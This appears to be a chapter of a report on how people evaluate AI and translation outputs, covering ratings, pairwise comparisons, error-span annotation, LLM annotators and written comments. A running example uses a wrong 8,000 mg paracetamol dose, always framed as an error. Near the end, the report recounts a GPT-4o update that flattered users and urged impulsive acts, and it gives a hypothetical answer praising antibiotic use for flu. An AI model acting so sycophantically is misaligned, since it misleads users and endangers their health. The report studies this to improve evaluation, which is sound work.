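Pairwise comparisons are useful despite what they lose, partly because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Their individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If a harsh rater scores everything one point lower, the difference between any two of that rater's scores stays the same. Taking the difference also removes any failure that both outputs share, so a comparison can't cancel a rater's harshness without also cancelling shared failures.

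The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave comparisons a mathematical basis in 1927. In his theory, the impression an item makes varies from moment to moment around a typical value, and a person comparing two items responds to the difference between the impressions. The Bradley-Terry model has nearly the same form but uses a logistic curve instead of Thurstone's normal curve. Chen and colleagues draw on Thurstone's work to explain their result. They reason that people who compare two visible answers don't need a remembered standard, so a drifting standard should barely affect their choices.

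A second item can also make a quality easier to judge. In 1996 Christopher Hsee reported an experiment in which people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare it with.

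A dose, like the number of entries in Hsee's dictionaries, is hard to judge on its own. A layperson may have no idea whether 8,000 mg is too much, but might well stop and check if the other answer gives 4,000 mg. Comparison could therefore improve recall for errors that appear in only one answer. If both answers give 8,000 mg, the match could make the figure look more trustworthy. Hsee also found that a torn cover mattered less once people could compare the dictionaries' contents. A rater might likewise forgive a visible defect in an answer because it includes more information than the other one.

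Zhao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that comparisons improve agreement. The same experts rated 150 paintings on five qualities and also chose between pairs. The correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. Part of this advantage may come from the amount of data, since each expert made 3,060 comparisons but gave only 250 ratings. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa was still higher for the real comparisons (0.373) than for the converted ratings (0.306). But the experts always did the ratings first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them.

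The comparisons also took about 108 of the 115 hours of expert time. One expert's comparisons took roughly 7 hours and correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons. Ratings from three experts took about 1.4 hours in total and correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from the full panel's ratings. If expert time is limited, scores from more raters may well produce a more stable ranking than comparisons from fewer raters.

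It's also unclear how far a result about paintings carries over to errors in text. Side-by-side reading seems to help annotators agree when they mark translation errors, but a painting has no equivalent of an error like a wrong dose. The experts could also agree on which painting was better without finding a fault in either.

### When ratings and choices disagree

If both formats measured the same thing, the answer with the higher score would usually win a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model of that time. One group of crowd workers scored each response from 1 to 7, and a different group chose between the two or called them equal. Combining three workers' judgments in each format gave these results:

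| Verdicts from scores and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A winner in one format, a tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues find that the formats disagree about 60% of the time, but most disagreements involve a tie, and reversals are much less common.

Much of the disagreement may also be ordinary variation between people. To measure agreement within the choice format, Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one of two verdicts was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement between one worker and three others. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so scores and choices agreed about as well as different workers' choices agreed with each other. Format could still have an effect, because the table compares two combined verdicts, which should be less noisy than one worker's and so should agree more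 often. But the 60% figure alone makes the effect look larger than the evidence supports.

Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, in which raters saw two responses together and scored both from 1 to 7. The winners implied by these scores differed from those implied by single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Since the scale was the same, the researchers suggest that people focus on different attributes when another response is present. To separate this effect from noise, we would need to know how often two sets of single ratings imply different winners.

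In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people both score responses and choose between them, which removed one source of variation. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each pair. A student's scores and choice agreed 60% of the time and indicated opposite winners only 12% of the time.

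Agreement between students was similar in both formats. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.48 for individual scores and 0.43 for choices that included a strength rating. When only the winning response counted, kappa was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore found no evidence that preference data are of higher quality. Only about a quarter of the most disputed items were the same in both formats. This suggests that the formats measure somewhat different things, but the students may also have been inconsistent.

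*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how inconsistent people's preferences are. Ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better", though the sample is too small to establish that difference. Still, if about a third of choices change within three days when the format stays the same, the 40% mismatch between formats in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment is less surprising.

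There may still be a real effect in addition to the noise. Bansal and colleagues found that contradictory pairs tended to have closer scores, and suggest that people then decide by whichever attribute they focus on. In their summary, people reward dense responses when scoring them singly and accurate ones when comparing. Their first worked example shows roughly the opposite, and it also contains a shared failure.

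One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used each of two names only once. Neither response contained a blank. Three annotators scored the responses separately and gave the shorter one an average of about 4 out of 7 and the longer one about 2, mostly because the responses broke instructions. Three other annotators compared the two responses. Two chose the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one boring. The third wrote that neither response had a blank but still had to pick a winner or call them equal, so only the written comment recorded that failure.

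The format can also change which AI model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, then had people evaluate the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people chose directly between responses, the reward model trained on choices improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the one trained on scores. When people gave scores instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The clear advantage of the reward model trained on choices disappeared under scoring, though the last two figures are too close to show a reversal.

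### Length and style in public arenas

Length and layout nearly always differ between two answers, and they are easier to compare than facts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government arena, acknowledges that some users may not read both responses carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Adjusting for style narrowed the rating gap between the top and bottom of ten models from 365 points to 208. On the usual rating scale, this lowers the top model's expected win rate against the bottom one from 89% to 77%.

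But a longer answer may win because it is more complete. A flu answer that adds the warning about cold remedies containing paracetamol is both longer and safer. This makes it hard to say how much of the 72% is bias.

Zilinskas and colleagues tried to separate these influences using about 137,000 decisive votes from the French arena. They added style features, such as length and the amount of bold text, to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the chance of A winning depends on the difference in the models' scores plus a weighted difference for each feature. With all features included, an answer that used one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning. The figure was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary.

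These effects are small for any one vote. In an otherwise even match, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. But many models are close in strength, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places. Comparisons with other benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. A developer can at least see from a large difference between them that a model's position depends on how its answers look.

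Length doesn't dominate every pairwise evaluation. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-play, the winner was longer in only 51.05% of comparisons. *SocialArena* attributes this to short outputs, detailed criteria and a requirement that raters justify every choice. Bansal and colleagues also found no length effect, with preferred and rejected responses both averaging 49.5 words, although most of their raters did not have to explain their choices. Their responses were short too, which suggests that keeping responses short may be enough to prevent a length effect, because raters who can easily read both answers in full have less need to judge by length.

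Developers can therefore reduce the influence of length by asking models for short answers, or adjust for it afterwards with a regression. Neither solves the problem in the flu example. The regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured, and if both answers give 8,000 mg as the limit, it has no difference in dose to use.

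## Marking the faulty passage: span annotation

If both flu answers give 8,000 mg as the limit, a rater who marks spans can highlight the figure in each. In a comparison, the shared error cancels out.

Machine translation researchers have developed span annotation furthest, partly because raters can compare every passage of a translation with the source text. Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. Its raters judge one segment at a time, usually a sentence or a paragraph, with the rest of the document available for context.

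### MQM: adding up the marks

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained rater highlights each error and gives it a type, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. The rater also marks it as major if it significantly changes the meaning, or minor if it is noticeable but doesn't. Evaluators then add up penalties. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, give the usual weights:

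| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Text left untranslated | 25 |

Suppose a German leaflet says that adults may take up to 4,000 mg of paracetamol per day, and a system translates this as "Adults may to take up to 8,000 mg of paracetamol per day", with no full stop. The wrong dose is a major accuracy error, "may to take" is a minor grammar error, and the full stop is a minor punctuation error:

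5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1

Lower scores are better, so a translation with the right dose and seven clumsy phrases would score 7 and rank below the one that recommends an overdose. The sum can therefore hide a serious error, much as an overall score can. But the individual marks are still available, so an evaluator can count major accuracy errors instead.

The sum also grows with the length of the text. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating both a segment and its translation would double the penalty without changing the quality.

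### ESA: marking first, then scoring

Kocmi and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a cheaper alternative to MQM. Raters mark each error as major or minor but don't choose a type, so they need no training in MQM's categories. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, where 33 means some of the meaning survives and 66 means most of it does. Evaluators rank systems by these scores, not by the sum of the marked errors.

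In one example, the English sentence "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted" became a German sentence about cabbages, kale and lard. The rater marked the words for cabbages and lard, then gave the translation a score of 17.

Marking errors first makes raters look for them before they settle on a score. To test whether this helps, Kocmi and colleagues collected new ratings of 13 English–German translations from WMT 2023, one of them by a human. They treated WMT's expert MQM ratings as the standard. ESA scores ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of systems the same way, compared with 69 for overall scores given without marking. When they added up the ESA marks instead, 70 pairs matched. A typical rater took 34 seconds per segment with ESA, compared with 49 in a new round of MQM.

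Ranking systems correctly is easier than finding every error, though. As an attention check, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Both groups of raters often missed the gibberish. ESA raters marked it 56% of the time and MQM raters 76%. The annotation format may not explain the gap, because different people did the two tasks and the MQM raters had more experience marking errors.

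The ESA score seems to reflect a few of the damaged passages that raters didn't mark. Raters marked the damage 56% of the time but scored the damaged version below the original 86% of the time. If they always gave a lower score when they marked the damage, and had an even chance of doing so when they didn't, the figure would be 78% (56 + 44/2), only 8 points less.

WMT now uses ESA on a large scale. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from the 2026 campaign, in which 383 raters marked 561,481 spans in the output of 48 systems. About half of the spans are marked as major errors, and none is labelled with an error type. A developer can read every major error in a system's output, but someone would have to classify the errors before the developer could count those involving numbers or names.

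The ESA scores also still depend on how they are averaged. Kanojia and colleagues' entry ranked 13th of 44 systems when they averaged over all segments, but 20th when they averaged within each document first. It did worst on spoken material, which made up 20% of its segments but 66% of its documents.

### How expert marks overturned crowd scores

Before MQM, WMT ranked systems by overall scores from 0 to 100. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method worked less well as systems improved, and wrongly ranked good human translations below machine output.

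In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark MQM errors in the output of top WMT 2020 systems for English–German and Chinese–English, with the full document in view. The experts' ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores and clearly placed human translations above machine ones.

Kocmi and colleagues found a milder version of the same conflict in the WMT 2023 data. The human translation ranked alone in the top group under expert MQM, but in the second group under overall scores. They suggest that people who give overall scores react more strongly to fluency and style, which accounted for 60% of the errors experts marked in the human translation.

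The 2021 reversal can't be attributed to highlighting alone, because the experts and the crowd also differed in skill and in how much context they saw. The reversal is also evidence against the crowd's ratings only if the human translations really were better. That was a reasonable assumption in 2021, but it no longer holds in general, so a method that ranks a machine translation above a human one today may well be right. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that MQM raters ranked the human translation first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

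The answer can also depend on which quality is being scored. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in English–Russian translations from WMT 2024 and then score accuracy and fluency separately. The best machine translation scored higher than the human one on accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) but lower on fluency (84.1 to 87.1).

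### Marking two translations side by side

Marking and comparing are compatible, since a rater can look at two translations together and still highlight the errors in each. Song and colleagues tested this with professional translators, who judged news translations in three formats:

- ordinary MQM, with one translation on screen
- side-by-side MQM, with two translations on screen and errors marked in both
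- side-by-side ranking, a five-point choice from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, with no marks

The same three people judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between raters can't explain the results. For each language pair, the researchers deliberately chose five pairs of systems of similar quality, which makes the task hard. They excluded one Chinese–English rater who marked far more errors than the others.

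To compare agreement across formats, they converted each rater's marks into a judgment that one translation was better or that the two were tied, then calculated Krippendorff's alpha. They also measured consistency, meaning how often a rater who marked an error in one translation marked the same error in the other.

| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
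| Alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistency, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Consistency, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |

Agreement was low in every format, and ranking alone barely improved on ordinary MQM. The only sizeable gain came in English–German, when raters both marked errors and compared translations. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas a rater who only ranks has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once.

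The change in consistency is much larger, and it matters when both systems make the same error. Under ordinary MQM, Chinese–English raters who marked an error in one translation usually failed to mark the same error in the other. If that error were the 8,000 mg dose, one system would lose five points for it and the other none, and the gap would look like a difference in quality. When raters saw the translations side by side, they usually marked a shared error in both. But measuring consistency can't reveal errors that raters overlooked in both translations.

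Song and colleagues acknowledge a confound. They collected the ordinary MQM marks in 2023 and the side-by-side judgments in 2024. The raters worked on other projects in between and may have improved with practice or changed their habits.

Comparing translations that raters saw together with those they didn't gives a rough check on this. Consistency rose even between translations that raters had not seen together, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German. Practice could explain that rise, but so could a habit of closer reading that raters picked up from the side-by-side task. For translations that they did see together, consistency rose by a further 21 and 16 percentage points. The passage of a year doesn't easily explain this extra gain, since consistency in 2023 was almost the same for both groups.

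With side-by-side marking, raters also found more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English. Some were errors that they had previously labelled as terminology or style. But when the researchers reviewed 50 random segments from the system with the largest increase, many of the accuracy errors had no mark at all in the earlier round. Seeing a second translation probably helps raters notice errors. English–German showed no similar increase, perhaps because accuracy is less of a problem between two closely related languages.

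The choice of format hardly affected how systems ranked. All three formats gave the same winner in every Chinese–English pair and in four of the five English–German pairs, and the one exception was not statistically significant. Ranking costs about a third less than MQM, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to know which system is better.

### Several translations on one screen

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to more than two translations. Professional translators used ESA to judge English–Japanese translations by nine systems and one human, with one to four translations on screen at a time. Unlike in Song and colleagues' study, all the layouts belonged to the same campaign, and the researchers randomized their order.

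| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between raters (points out of 100) | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations of the same source text at once. Compared with showing one at a time, this cut the time per segment by 31%, partly because raters didn't have to reread the source for each translation. It also brought raters' scores closer together and made the ranking of systems slightly more stable.

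But raters marked 21% fewer errors, and neither agreement nor stability can show whether that is a problem. If the missing marks were real errors, recall fell by about a fifth. Recall stayed the same only if at least 0.4 of the original 1.9 marks per segment were false alarms. That is possible, since a rater might mark an unusual word in one translation but accept it after seeing it in two others. The same reasoning would lead a rater to accept a wrong dose that appears in all three.

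The scores are also ambiguous. All ten translators, including the human, scored higher with three translations on screen than with one. The lowest-ranked system, Laniqo, rose from 58.0 to 64.5, and the highest-ranked, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80.4 to 83.2. Raters would give higher scores if they overlooked errors, but also if they saw the alternatives and decided that a flaw was less serious than it first seemed.

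Other evidence suggests that comparison can raise recall. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), native Russian speakers with good English but no translation training marked errors in English–Russian translations. Measured against professional linguists' marks, they found 31.8% of the errors when they saw one translation at a time and 39.3% when they saw two. The share of their marks that matched an expert's barely changed (46.4% and 47.1%), so the higher recall didn't come from marking more text indiscriminately.

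The amount of time raters saved may explain why the two studies differ. In *Beyond Prompts*, side-by-side annotation saved only about 5% of raters' time, compared with 31% in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment with three translations. Perhaps comparison helps raters find errors only if they use the time saved to read more closely rather than finish sooner. Nobody has tested this, and the studies also differ in language and instructions. An evaluator who wants to show several outputs on one screen could first plant some errors and measure recall under each layout.

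### How many errors go unmarked

Even qualified raters leave many errors unmarked, so evaluators shouldn't treat unmarked text as correct.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues compared the marks that three groups of annotators made on the same English–Russian translations. The first group, WMT's own ESA raters, spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment. The second group also used ESA but had stricter language requirements and more examples of errors in its guidelines. The third group, professional linguists, used a more detailed form.

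| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Second group, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional linguists, detailed form | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The WMT marks overlapped with only 21% of the errors the linguists marked. The two ESA groups differed from each other much more than the second group differed from the linguists, so the researchers suggest that the choice of raters may matter more than the choice of protocol. However, the groups differed in skill, guidelines and time, so the comparison isn't controlled. The second group saw eight translations of each segment together, which suggests that showing several outputs on one screen doesn't necessarily lead to few marks.

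MQM has the same problem. Kocmi and colleagues had experienced MQM raters mark texts that WMT's experts had already marked. The new raters found 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's experts had found 3.37. A developer who saw only the new raters' annotations would think the systems made about a sixth as many errors as the experts had found.

*Beyond Prompts* measured recall more directly, on 600 English–Russian translations. Professional linguists rated the severity of each error from 1 to 5, and the last column covers errors they rated 4 or 5.

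| Raters | Share of experts' marks found | Share of experts' severe errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Untrained raters, two translations on screen | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| Untrained raters, one translation on screen | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| WMT raters, ESA | 12.3% | 26.6% |

The WMT raters missed nearly three quarters of the severe errors, so a passage left unmarked by a fast rater is only weak evidence that it has no error. A fast rater's mark is fairly good evidence of an error, since an expert had also marked 62% of what the WMT raters marked, the highest rate of the four groups.

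Even among experts, one found only 46.8% of the errors another had marked. If every mark were a real error and experts missed errors independently, 46.8% would estimate a single expert's recall, and three experts together would find 1 − 0.532³ ≈ 85% of errors. A single expert's recall is probably higher than 46.8%, because some marks are matters of taste that another expert could reasonably reject. But a third expert would probably add less than the calculation implies, because experts tend to find the same errors hard to spot.

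### Faults that are hard to highlight

When a translation omits something, the rater has no text to highlight, so ESA adds the word "[MISSING]" to the translation for raters to highlight instead. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a translation dropped the label naming the speaker, and the rater marked "[MISSING]" and gave a score of 86. In the WMT 2026 data, 12.7% of marks have no width and only show where something should be inserted.

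A tag gives the rater somewhere to record an omission, but the rater still has to notice it. A translator can find omissions by going through the source text. Raters of the flu answer have no source text that includes the warning about cold remedies containing paracetamol. Outside translation, the tag would probably work best with a list of points that a good answer should cover.

Other faults are in the text but have no single location. Suppose a user says they are treating their flu with leftover antibiotics, which don't work against viruses, and the model compliments their preparedness, agrees that rest is important and wishes them well. No phrase is clearly wrong, but the answer as a whole flatters the user when it should correct them. Or suppose an answer about a herbal remedy lists three real benefits and none of the known risks. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the answer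 would still mislead the reader.

Highlighting works poorly for these faults, as it does for a flu answer written throughout in jargon. Kasner and colleagues accept that span marking is poorly suited to omissions and overall style, and advise combining it with other methods. ESA combines it with a final score, so a rater can give the herbal answer 30 without marking anything. That score would at least show that something is wrong, and the rater could explain what in a comment box.

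Even when a fault has a location, raters may disagree about where it starts and ends. One might highlight "8,000", another "8,000 mg" and a third the whole sentence. Evaluators can largely solve this by treating any overlap as a match. Deciding how many errors to count is harder. In another of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, the system chose the wrong German verb, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong, so the rater made two marks for one mistake. Under MQM's weights, the second mark would double the penalty.

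Raters often disagree about whether there is an error at all. Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM raters to mark the same documents again two months later. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with one the same rater had marked the other time, and only 8% also had the same severity and detailed type. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared separate rounds of human ESA marks from WMT 2025. The rounds' agreement on which segments had no errors had an F1 score of 0.47, where F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when two sets are identical. Raters agreed more about major errors than about minor ones.

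Raters can also disagree about error types. Popov, Negodin and colleagues complain that MQM's core list has 36 subcategories, some of which overlap, but none for common faults such as saying the same thing twice. A rater using ESA can highlight a fault that no designer foresaw, such as a brand name that keeps appearing in the flu answer. But without a type or comment, someone reading the data later may not understand what was wrong with the name.

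### Language models as span annotators

Careful marking takes a lot of expert time, so it may help to have language models do some of it. Kasner and colleagues compared models with people on three tasks: finding errors in texts generated from data (such as weather forecasts), translation errors, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the same guidelines as the human raters and had to give a reason for each mark.

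The researchers then checked samples of the marks by hand and judged 49.5% of the models' marks to be fully correct, compared with 45.3% of the marks by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. These samples aren't quite comparable, because the models' marks came partly from the propaganda task, while the crowd workers' came only from the generated texts. The check also measured only false alarms, not how many errors each group missed. Still, it suggests that the models were about as reliable as the crowd workers. Marking 1,000 of the generated texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

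A model and a human annotator may both mark errors correctly but mark different ones. Only 24% of the text in the models' correct marks overlapped with human marks of the same type. This is a problem if the model is meant to reproduce human judgments, but an advantage if the goal is to find more errors.

Newer models do considerably better. In *Beyond Prompts*, GPT-5.4, given short instructions and two annotated examples, found 51.5% of the errors that experts had marked and 74.7% of the severe ones. Another expert found 46.8% and 65.3%, with slightly lower precision. Merging the marks of three models raised recall to 60.3% overall and 82.0% for severe errors. The researchers estimate that annotating 10,000 segments would cost $85 with GPT-5.4, $1,720 with the merged system and $48,920 with one professional linguist.

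The researchers developed these instructions on the same English–Russian translations, which may have inflated the result. However, GPT-5.4 also had higher recall than a second human rater on WMT's MQM data for English–German (41.5% to 31.8%) and Chinese–English (50.6% to 44.5%).

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reached a less favourable conclusion. On WMT data, people agreed significantly better with each other than with any model it tested. The two studies used different models and instructions, which could account for much of the difference. Results also depend on how complete the human marks are. When Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on English–Italian ESA data, it found 60.1% of the errors that people had marked, but only 11.6% of its own marks matched a human mark. Some of the unmatched marks must be false alarms. But if WMT's Italian raters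 overlooked as much as the Russian ones did, many could be real errors.

Layout affects models differently from people. With two translations in the prompt instead of one, the models ranked translations better but found fewer of the errors that experts had marked. Gemini 3 Flash's recall fell from 38.9% to 32.5%, for example, while the untrained human raters' recall rose. A developer who wants a list of errors should therefore give a model one output at a time, even if people work better with two.

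Kasner and colleagues suggest having a model mark the text first and a person correct the marks. The person can then spend less time searching for errors and more time checking whether, say, 8,000 mg is too much. But they may trust the model and read the unmarked passages less carefully, in which case they will probably miss the errors the model missed. Having the person mark the text before seeing the model's marks would avoid this, but would lose most of the time saved.

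## Written reasons: finding failures nobody listed

A rater who highlights a brand name throughout the flu answer can add "It keeps trying to sell me one brand" in a few seconds, so the developer doesn't have to guess what the highlights mean.

Free text works well for reporting omissions too, since a rater can write "doesn't mention that cold remedies also contain paracetamol". A written reason can also expose a bad judgment. If a rater prefers answer A because 8,000 mg "sounds more effective", a developer who reads this knows to discard the vote, which would otherwise look like any other.

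### What people thought gave a machine away

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of written reasons that exposed bad judgments. Crowd workers judged whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. Those who saw texts by OpenAI's GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. A different group saw texts by GPT-3, a much stronger model, and was right 49.9% of the time, which is about chance.

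The workers also had to explain why a text was definitely human or say how to make it seem more human, and their answers showed that many had mistaken ideas about what models could do. One judged a text human because it was about love, and another because it lacked an Oxford comma, which the worker thought a computer would have included. Workers cited spelling and grammar errors both as evidence that a text was human and as evidence that it was machine-written. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that GPT-3 wrote as well as people did.

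To find out how common each reason was, Clark and colleagues labelled 150 comments. They drafted a list of labels, tested it on comments from a pilot study, first together and then separately, and revised it. Two of them then labelled each comment, and a comment could have several labels. About 47% of the labels concerned form, such as grammar and style. Another 25% concerned content, such as factual accuracy, and the rest concerned beliefs about machines.

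The comments also showed a change that was barely visible in the scores. Another group of workers first practised on three texts and saw the correct answers with explanations. Their accuracy was only 55%, but the share of labels about content doubled to 50%. The practice seems to have made them pay more attention to meaning, though they may partly have been imitating the explanations. The specific misconceptions are probably out of date, since far more people have now used a chatbot.

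### How a rare remark gets lost

A sample of 150 comments is large enough to show what people usually mention, which was the aim, but too small to find rare failures. Clark and colleagues picked 50 of the 130 workers in each group and one of each worker's five comments, so each comment had a 1 in 13 chance of being coded. Suppose one comment in 500 about the flu answers points out the wrong dose. A random sample of 150 would include no such comment 74% of the time (0.998^150 ≈ 0.74).

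Quality filters can remove comments even earlier. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of participants, for reasons including short, vague or copied explanations. This sensibly excludes careless workers, but a strict filter could also exclude someone who wrote only "dose??".

A coder then has to interpret the comment. "Lovely clear answer, though isn't 8,000 mg a lot?" could easily end up under "clarity" if the coder can choose only one label. A comment about an unforeseen failure may fit no label. Clark and colleagues put miscellaneous and vague comments in a separate category and left it out of their analysis. In one of these comments, an annotator wanted a text to be less "gender-dicey", which could be a complaint about stereotypes but is too vague to tell. The miscellaneous category is probably the best place to start looking for new kinds of failure.

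Next, the team groups the labels into a taxonomy, a structured list of failure types. If "wrong dose" goes under "factual errors" along with wrong dates and misspelled names, the category name won't show readers that some of these errors could kill someone. Finally, the team counts how often each complaint appears. If one comment in 500 mentions a wrong dose and 60 say the answer was too long, a chart of the most common complaints would put the dose far below length. Ranking complaints by frequency therefore has much the same weakness as averaging overall scores.

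Teams can avoid much of this loss by having a language model read every comment, recording severity separately from topic, and having an expert review anything that might be dangerous, even if only one person mentioned it.

### Why experts rejected a model's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, used written reasons on a larger scale. For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the professionals wrote detailed justifications.

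The researchers grouped these justifications by why the model lost. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 most often lost because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Based on this difference, which a win rate couldn't have shown, the researchers wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, including how they looked. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

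But each loss received only one label, or none if the reason was unclear. A medical report with an ugly table and a wrong diagnosis would count as a formatting failure or an accuracy failure, but not both. The labels also don't distinguish a wrong diagnosis from a minor miscalculation.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had other experts rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. About 3% of the failures were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and roughly another 26% of the ratings were "bad". In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. These ratings added the information about severity that the labels lacked, but only for work that had lost its comparison. If an expert preferred a polished report despite a dangerous recommendation, the second group did not rate it.

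### The GPT-4o update that "felt" slightly off

Even when a warning reaches decision-makers, they may give it too little weight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a small number of users tried a new model in an A/B test before its release and seemed to like it, based on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good, but some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

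None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, though, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have backed up their unease. Users often enjoy agreement, so asking them which model they prefer is a poor way to detect excessive agreement.

A more specific comment might have carried more weight. If a tester had reported that the model agreed with both sides of an argument, OpenAI could have checked how often this happened. The account doesn't include how often testers have vague worries about models that turn out to be fine, so we can't judge from it how much weight such worries deserve in general. But asking a tester for a few example conversations takes little effort. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

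### How much a specific comment helps

Users also point out faults during ordinary conversations, for example by telling a chatbot it has the wrong day. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such comments help a model correct its answer.

In one experiment, Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. It reversed cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. It then wrote three comments on each error in the style of a casual user. One explained how to fix the error, another only described the problem, and the third only said the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, revised the flawed answers with or without a comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether they had fixed the error.

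| Comment | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, and the paper's main text gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen3-8B. Even so, telling Qwen3-8B that its answer is wrong, which is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, helps much less than explaining how to fix it.

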